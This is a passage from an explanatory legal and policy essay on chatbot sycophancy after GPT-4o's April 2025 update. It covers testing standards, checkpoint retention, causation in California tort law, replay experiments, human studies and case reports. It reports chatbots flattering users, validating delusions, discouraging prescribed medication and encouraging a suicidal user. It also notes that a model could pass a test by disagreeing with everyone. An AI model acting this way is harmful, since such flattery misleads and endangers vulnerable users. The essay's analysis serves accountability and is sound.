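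The comparison version is the most expensive requirement, and its design affects which problems it can detect. OpenAI tested its April changes separately and then combined them, which can miss a problem that appears only when two changes act together. For an update with four changes, a better procedure is to train the combined model and then four more versions, each leaving out one change. If the flattery disappears when the developer removes either of two changes, it depended on both. This procedure can still fail if either of two changes is enough to cause the problem, because removing one leaves the other in place. Testing every combination would show which changes cause the problem, alone or together, but would take 16 versions. A standard could let developers screen for problems with smaller models or shorter training runs, though the results may not carry over to the full model.

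A standard that limits how often a model is sycophantic also has to set a minimum number of test conversations. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 relevant conversations, a developer needs to test about 3,000 of them with no failures. For one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. These figures assume that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. The standard would also need to limit how often the model contradicts users who are right, since a model could otherwise pass by disagreeing with everyone.

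Keeping checkpoints costs little by comparison. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, so 20 checkpoints would take up about 40 terabytes. Ten years would be a sensible retention period because that is the usual final limit for claims under the Product Liability Directive. The checkpoints would need good security because any of them could be stolen.

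### Can a benchmark serve as a legal test?

Researchers do not agree on how to measure sycophancy. The conflicting results for OLMo 3 suggest that a score can depend heavily on how the test challenges the model. A developer that could choose its own benchmark would pick the one that made its model look best. The harms also differ greatly. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists worsened mental illness, financial loss, medical harm and emotional dependence, and a quiz on factual questions is a poor measure of emotional dependence.

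This is a good reason to use more than one score, but testing is still possible. A standard can specify how long the conversation lasts and how hard the user pushes. Car safety rules similarly test front and side impacts separately. A sycophancy standard could set separate limits for factual errors, delusions and dangerous plans, and require results for vulnerable users as well as an average.

Gilbert and colleagues raised the deeper objection that fixed thresholds cannot capture how a system that learns from feedback will perform in the real world. GPT-4o did not keep learning between updates, so the objection applies less strongly to it, but a new memory feature or an unusually persistent user could still change its behaviour. A threshold would work better as a minimum, with new tests after each update, change in deployment, or cluster of similar complaints. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court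 could still find that a developer whose model had passed every test should have done more.

### Who writes the standards, and how quickly?

Companies have a strong influence on standards because they employ many of the people who understand the technology and can spare the time for committee work. Questions about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21 were followed by a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. A committee of developers might well prefer a duty to keep records over a limit that their models could fail. But excluding developers would be a mistake, because outsiders may not know which tests are practical or which are easy to cheat. Having someone else decide a standard's legal effect is better protection. The Commission can refuse to list a weak standard, and a court can treat it as too lax.

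Drafting is also slow. IEEE authorised work on its empathy standard in March 2024, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. IEEE approved the text on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI was due to retire the model. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft on how AI systems keep logs, went out for comment in May 2026, about 15 months late. Publication is planned for May 2027.

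CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded to such delays with a temporary fast track. If a draft gets enough support during the comment stage, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. They also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. CMS, a law firm, reported that several committee members thought these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Under the fast track, a fault that someone has already pointed out could stay in a published standard until the next version.

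A standard on preference training could avoid some of this delay by separating the requirements that need frequent updates from those that don't. The duties to record rewards, compare versions and keep checkpoints should last for years, while a smaller group could revise the test conversations every few months. That arrangement creates a legal difficulty in the United States, where some state courts do not let a legislature adopt in advance whatever a private body may later write. A state could avoid the problem by having a public agency approve each new set of tests.

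## What would prove that a training method caused a person's injury?

The most convincing proof would come from an experiment in which the developer retrains the model without the disputed reward signal, then replays the injured person's conversation on both versions. This could show that the training changed the model's replies, but not that the replies changed what the person did. The evidence on that point is weaker. Experiments on people have measured changes in their attitudes and attachments, but not psychosis or suicide.

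### Four links

A plaintiff who blames the training has to connect it to the injury in four steps.

| Link | What the plaintiff has to show | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training to model | The method made the model more likely to behave this way | Retraining without the disputed signal |
| Model to replies | That tendency produced the replies this person received | Replaying the conversation on both versions |
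| Replies to person | The replies changed what the person believed or did | The person's own words, witnesses, and experiments on other people |
| Conduct to injury | The belief or act led to the injury | Medical records |

Fairly good evidence for every link may not be enough. If each link is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold is 0.8^4, or 41%. A plaintiff who defines the defect as the model's tendency, not the training behind it, needs to prove only the last three. The chance that those three hold is 0.8^3, or 51%, which is just enough to win a civil case. Jurors don't multiply probabilities like this, but the calculation illustrates why a family may win compensation without proving that the training was to blame.

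### What do courts ask?

California's "substantial factor" test usually gives the same answer as asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The main exception, which the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), is for two independent causes that were each enough to cause the injury. If a chatbot and an online forum each pushed someone into the same dangerous act, and either alone would have been enough, neither company can avoid liability by arguing that the other's product would have caused the injury anyway.

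As with a design defect, the comparison is with the same chatbot trained without the disputed signal, not with no chatbot at all.

In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court relaxed the proof of causation required in asbestos cancer cases, because nobody can trace a cancer to particular fibres. A plaintiff can prove causation by showing that the defendant's product contributed substantially to the total dose, and so to the risk. Someone who became deluded over months of conversation with a chatbot might ask a court to apply the same rule, since no expert could identify which reply caused the delusion. A developer such as OpenAI would answer that scientists already knew asbestos causes cancer. For chatbots, general causation (whether flattering replies can cause a delusion at all) is still in dispute, and a plaintiff has to prove it before reaching specific causation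 (whether they caused this one). EU courts can sometimes presume a causal link, but US plaintiffs get no such presumption.

Proving either kind of causation usually requires expert witnesses, and a judge decides whether the jury will hear them. In federal court, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) and the evidence rules require the side calling an expert to show that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012) gave California judges a similar role and requires them to exclude speculative testimony. For new scientific techniques, California courts also consider whether scientists in the field generally accept them, a test from *People v. Kelly* (1976). OpenAI might argue that replaying conversations is a new scientific technique. A plaintiff could reply that running a program twice on the same input is ordinary testing.

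An expert can also draw too strong a conclusion from sound studies. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the US Supreme Court allowed judges to reject an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. An expert would risk exclusion if, without further evidence, they applied findings from a small open model to GPT-4o or used findings about people's reluctance to apologise to explain a suicide.

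### Retraining and saved versions

If OpenAI repeated its April 2025 training with and without the thumbs-up signal, one run of each would not be quite enough to show the signal's effect, because two runs of the same training method can produce slightly different models. Suppose OpenAI trained three models with the signal and three without. There are 20 ways to choose three models from six, so if the signal made no difference, the three models trained with it would be the three most sycophantic only one time in 20.

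Comparing saved checkpoints is much cheaper and shows at which stage the behaviour appeared, but it cannot separate the effects of reward signals that the developer used in the same stage. Comparing the April version with the March version that replaced it has the same limitation.

OpenAI often tests changes separately, so it may already have a model trained with the thumbs-up signal and none of the other April changes. That model would show only the effect of the signal by itself.

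### Replaying a conversation

Suppose Daniel, a teacher, comes to believe over six weeks that his neighbours are spying on him through the wiring. A chatbot agrees with him. He tears out a live cable and suffers severe burns.

Daniel's lawyers find 200 messages in which he expressed the belief. For each one, they give the conversation up to that point to two versions of the model, one trained with the disputed signal and one without it. They use the original system prompt, memory and settings, and collect 50 replies from each version because a chatbot's answers vary. Psychiatrists then label the replies without knowing which version produced them, using a definition of harmful validation that both sides fixed in advance. The version trained with the signal harmfully validates the belief in 62% of its replies, compared with 21% for the version trained without it.

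For every 62 harmful replies from the first version, the second would produce only 21. A harmful reply that Daniel received at one of these points therefore had at least a 66% chance (41 in 62) of being better without the signal. The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the lawyers treat the test as only 200 independent observations, rather than 10,000 replies per version, the margin of error on the 41-point gap is about nine points.

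An average can still mislead. If both versions nearly always validated Daniel on the night he tore out the cable, the signal may have made little difference when it mattered most. The lawyers should choose the most important messages before seeing the results, then report the results for those messages separately.

The larger problem is that a replay keeps Daniel's messages the same. If the chatbot had told him in the first week that the wiring was probably harmless, he might have argued, called an electrician or closed the app. He would not then have written the same 199 messages. If each better reply had even a 10% chance of changing what he wrote next, the chance that his messages would stay the same through 20 such replies is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The replay also gives the version without the signal weeks of the other version's flattery as its own earlier replies, and it may continue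 in the same style. A replay from late in the conversation could therefore make the two versions look more alike than they were.

A replay is good evidence of how another version would have answered the next message, but not of how the six weeks would have gone. Daniel's lawyers could use another AI model to play him from the beginning, but the result would depend on how well it imitated a man losing touch with reality. Replaying his early messages is safest, because neither version's replies would have had much chance to influence him by then.

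### Do sycophantic replies change people?

Experiments on people can show that flattery affects beliefs, because researchers randomly assign who receives it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

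This experiment is good evidence that a short conversation can change someone's judgement. It is less useful for showing the effect of a training method, because the researchers controlled the chatbot's manner through instructions. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Removing a reward signal would probably make a model less flattering rather than disapproving, so the experiment may overstate the effect of removing one.

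Effects are smaller in studies that include a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral version, but they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with the neutral version did.

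In the best-known long trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, but did not test sycophancy. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not control how long people used the chatbot, and people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

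The trial's results for its assigned conditions are of little use to a plaintiff. The original paper reported slightly better results for voice than text after adjusting for time spent, but voice itself made people talk for longer, so that adjustment can distort the comparison. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

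In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing the model itself by adjusting an open model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend its users. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the friendlier ones raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by about six points out of 100 and brought no discernible benefit to their wellbeing. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment. Experts often treat an effect that grows with the dose as a sign of causation, but they could not assume from this trial that more of the behaviour always does more harm. The trial also tested how strongly a model seeks friendship, which is different from how readily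 it agrees with a delusion.

For a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that a warning would have changed what happened. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people and a sycophantic chatbot. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it and their wish to use it again. It did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. This helps OpenAI answer a claim about warnings, but it also helps a plaintiff argue that only a safer model would have worked. The reduced wish to return might matter more over several months than in one conversation.

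None of these trials could ethically try to make anyone psychotic, but theoretical work supplies some of the missing evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs perfectly in response to evidence, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still make that user confident in something false. A plaintiff could use this to explain how a person without an illness might be misled, but a simulation cannot show how often that happens.

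### Patients and users in crisis

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this figure does not measure how often ChatGPT causes either condition. The company's automated system may also miss people or flag the wrong ones.

OpenAI could learn much more from an A/B test, because it can assign users to each version at random. Suppose 0.07% of users show such signs in a week on the old version, and OpenAI wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.105% on the new one. By the usual statistical standard, it would need about 112,000 of its 800 million users on each version. It would be wrong to deliberately expose people to a version it believed was dangerous, but OpenAI could reanalyze data from tests it had already run. A plaintiff would want to find out early whether the April test was large enough and whether OpenAI kept the conversations.

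In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients in Tennessee and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, but by then more people were using chatbots and more doctors probably knew to ask about them. The researchers say their design cannot establish causation. The search may also have missed many patients whose doctors never recorded their chatbot use.

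Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, studied 185 reports that people sent to a support group. Raters found delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That timing fits the April update having caused the harm, but OpenAI also introduced memory across chats that month, and overall use was growing. The group began collecting reports in August 2025, so the dates may cluster in those months because people were reporting recent events.

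Case reports contain more detail about individual patients, including other possible causes of their illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her chat log began three months before she came to hospital, but she also had a fever, was confused and had not slept for a week. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed psychosis, so the chatbot could have prolonged his illness but not started it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

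### From a group to one person

If a good study existed, a court could use it to estimate the chance that a chatbot caused a particular person's illness. Suppose 25 in every 10,000 users of a sycophantic model become psychotic, compared with 10 in every 10,000 similar users of a less sycophantic one. The relative risk (RR) is 25/10, or 2.5. Fifteen of the 25 cases are extra, so the share due to the sycophantic model is:

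(RR − 1) / RR = 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%

If nothing else is known about a patient, the model is more likely than not to have caused the illness when the relative risk is above 2. At exactly 2, the probability is 50%, so some courts look for a risk that has more than doubled. The Ninth Circuit did so in 1995, applying California law, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back to it.

The 60% figure assumes that the study was unbiased, that the two groups were otherwise alike, and that the plaintiff resembles the people in it. It also assumes that the model did not protect some users while harming others, or bring forward an illness that would have occurred anyway. If it did either, its true share could be higher. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. If the study's estimate of the relative risk ranged from 1.3 to 4.8, the share would range from 23% to 79%.

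A claim can still succeed with a relative risk below 2 if details about the plaintiff raise the probability that the training method caused the injury. A person with no drug use or history of mental illness, whose chatbot supplied each part of the delusion, has a better case than the average patient in a study. None of the trials above measured a relative risk for psychosis or suicide, so plaintiffs currently depend heavily on such details.

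### Illness, memory and prompts

A plaintiff who was already ill can still have a claim, because a defendant who makes an existing condition worse is liable for the worsening. This rule suits cases where a chatbot amplified symptoms, but the plaintiff has to separate the extra harm from what would have happened anyway. The plaintiff's expert doesn't have to rule out every other cause. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a California appeal court restored a bladder cancer verdict after the trial judge had wrongly required the expert to do so.

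*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. GPT-4o told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." His doctors thought the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness. But the chatbot discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic they had prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. A claim for only part of the injury, the delay in his treatment, would be stronger than a claim for the whole episode, but it might be worth little because he accepted the medicine once he was on a psychiatric ward.

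His recovery is harder to interpret. Doctors who suspect a drug often stop it and see whether the patient improves. The hospital restricted his use of ChatGPT and he did improve, but he was also sleeping, taking medicine and no longer using recreational drugs. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a doctor. This informal replay suggests that a safer reply was possible, but it provides little evidence about training because the two systems could have differed in many other ways.

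A replay can separate memory from training if the tester changes one at a time. These invented figures extend Daniel's case.

| Rate of harmful validation | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the signal | 62% | 50% |
| Trained without it | 21% | 18% |

Removing the signal reduces the rate by 41 points with memory on and 32 with it off. Turning memory off reduces the rate by 12 points with the signal and 3 without it. Most of the problem therefore comes from the training, though memory makes it worse. If one company is responsible for both, the difference may not affect the compensation it owes, but it does affect which decision a court should order it to change.

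The lawyers should also test the effect of the user's own instructions. Shah and Morrin found no request for flattery in the transcript they read, but noted that their patient might have made one in another chat. If Daniel told the chatbot to treat his fears as true for a story he was writing, the lawyers should run the replay with and without that instruction.

### When do suicide and crime break the chain?

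California courts have sometimes treated suicide as the person's own independent act. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court held that someone who negligently causes a mental condition can be liable for a suicide if the condition produced an impulse the person could not control. If the person understood the act and could have resisted, the suicide counts as an independent cause and the defendant is not liable. The rule is more favorable to the plaintiff when the defendant intended to cause serious distress, but few people would accuse OpenAI of that.

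A plaintiff can answer that suicide cannot be an unforeseeable interruption when the precaution was meant to prevent it. California courts have held hospitals responsible on this basis for patients they knew to be suicidal. OpenAI, though not a hospital, trains ChatGPT to recognise people at risk. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeal court rejected a suit over a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court thought the death was not reasonably foreseeable and held that the First Amendment protected the songs. Unlike a recorded song, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot's reply may be to someone who has just said they want to die.

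Crimes by users raise a similar issue. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was the danger its contest created. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned, according to Law360. Under the reasoning in *Weirum*, a plaintiff could respond with conversations in which the danger was plain, or with tests in which the model regularly encouraged violent users.

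### What can Alice Carrier's chronology prove?

Alice Carrier's conversations are unusually useful as evidence because she raised the same subject with ChatGPT over 16 months. According to *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, she asked about suicidal thoughts in March 2024, and ChatGPT encouraged her to contact someone she trusted, call a helpline and consider therapy. In January 2025 it again encouraged her to seek human connection. By June 2025 it offered to be the person who would "sit in the darkness" with her. She died on 2 July, hours after her last exchange with it.

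This order of events can rule out some explanations. The April update came a week after her 17 April conversation about suicide, and OpenAI had withdrawn it before the replies in June and July. GPT-4o as first released is also an incomplete explanation, because the replies were still good when it became her default model in May 2024.

The chronology cannot show that later training caused the change. Between the good replies and the bad ones, OpenAI updated the model several times and expanded its memory. Carrier, who had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in high school, also went through a breakup in January 2025 and argued with her partner in the last days of her life, so she may have written to ChatGPT differently. The replies were still mixed at the end, as ChatGPT gave her a crisis number on the evening before she died. Her mother's lawyers count about 41 occasions when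 Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts, and rating the replies to all of them would be fairer than comparing a few examples.

Swapping messages between model versions could answer part of the causation question. A tester would give the user's messages from March 2024 to the July 2025 model, and her messages from July 2025 to the older model. If the newer model answered both sets badly and the older one answered both well, the model had changed. If both models answered the July messages badly, her circumstances or the length of the conversation would be a better explanation. The tester would still need to compare results with memory on and off before anyone could blame the training.

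Carrier's final conversations contain better evidence that the replies affected her. The complaint says that ChatGPT suggested, without any basis, that her partner was seeing someone else. If that idea appeared first in a reply and then in Carrier's messages to ChatGPT or her friends, it probably came from the chatbot. The source of a general feeling of despair would be much harder to trace. Her mother would still have to show that the idea contributed to Carrier's death, and not only to her distress that day.

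### Which records should the parties keep?

OpenAI's account of the April update describes many of the records a plaintiff would need.

| Record | What it could help prove |
|---|---|
| Reward signals and their weights for each version | What the training favoured |
| Ablations (tests that leave out one part of the training) and tests of single changes | Which change caused the behaviour |
| Checkpoints, reward models and training data | The material for a replay or retraining |
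| A/B results and the conversations behind them | Whether a version affected its users |
| Launch reviews and testers' comments | What the company knew, though not that the model caused harm |
| Full logs, with the model version, system prompt, memory and settings | What this person received, and why |

The transcript on a user's phone is not enough to replay the conversation, because it leaves out the system prompt and may not identify the version of the model, which OpenAI sometimes changed without an announcement. The plaintiff should also keep records such as medical notes, messages to friends and conversations with other chatbots. Relatives should export the account before closing it.

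In California, a party can ask to inspect, copy, test or sample electronic information that the other side holds. A plaintiff could use this to request a replay on saved versions of the model, with their own expert watching and a court order protecting OpenAI's trade secrets. Forcing OpenAI to train a new model would be harder, because discovery normally covers what already exists. The two sides could agree on a joint experiment, or the plaintiff could offer to pay for a smaller one.

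Companies generally must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and courts can penalise those that destroy it. But routine deletion may remove the evidence before then. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by news publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. That duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, and it did not cover reward weights or checkpoints. A plaintiff's first letter to a developer should therefore name the model versions the person used, the versions immediately before and after them, and the training records for each.
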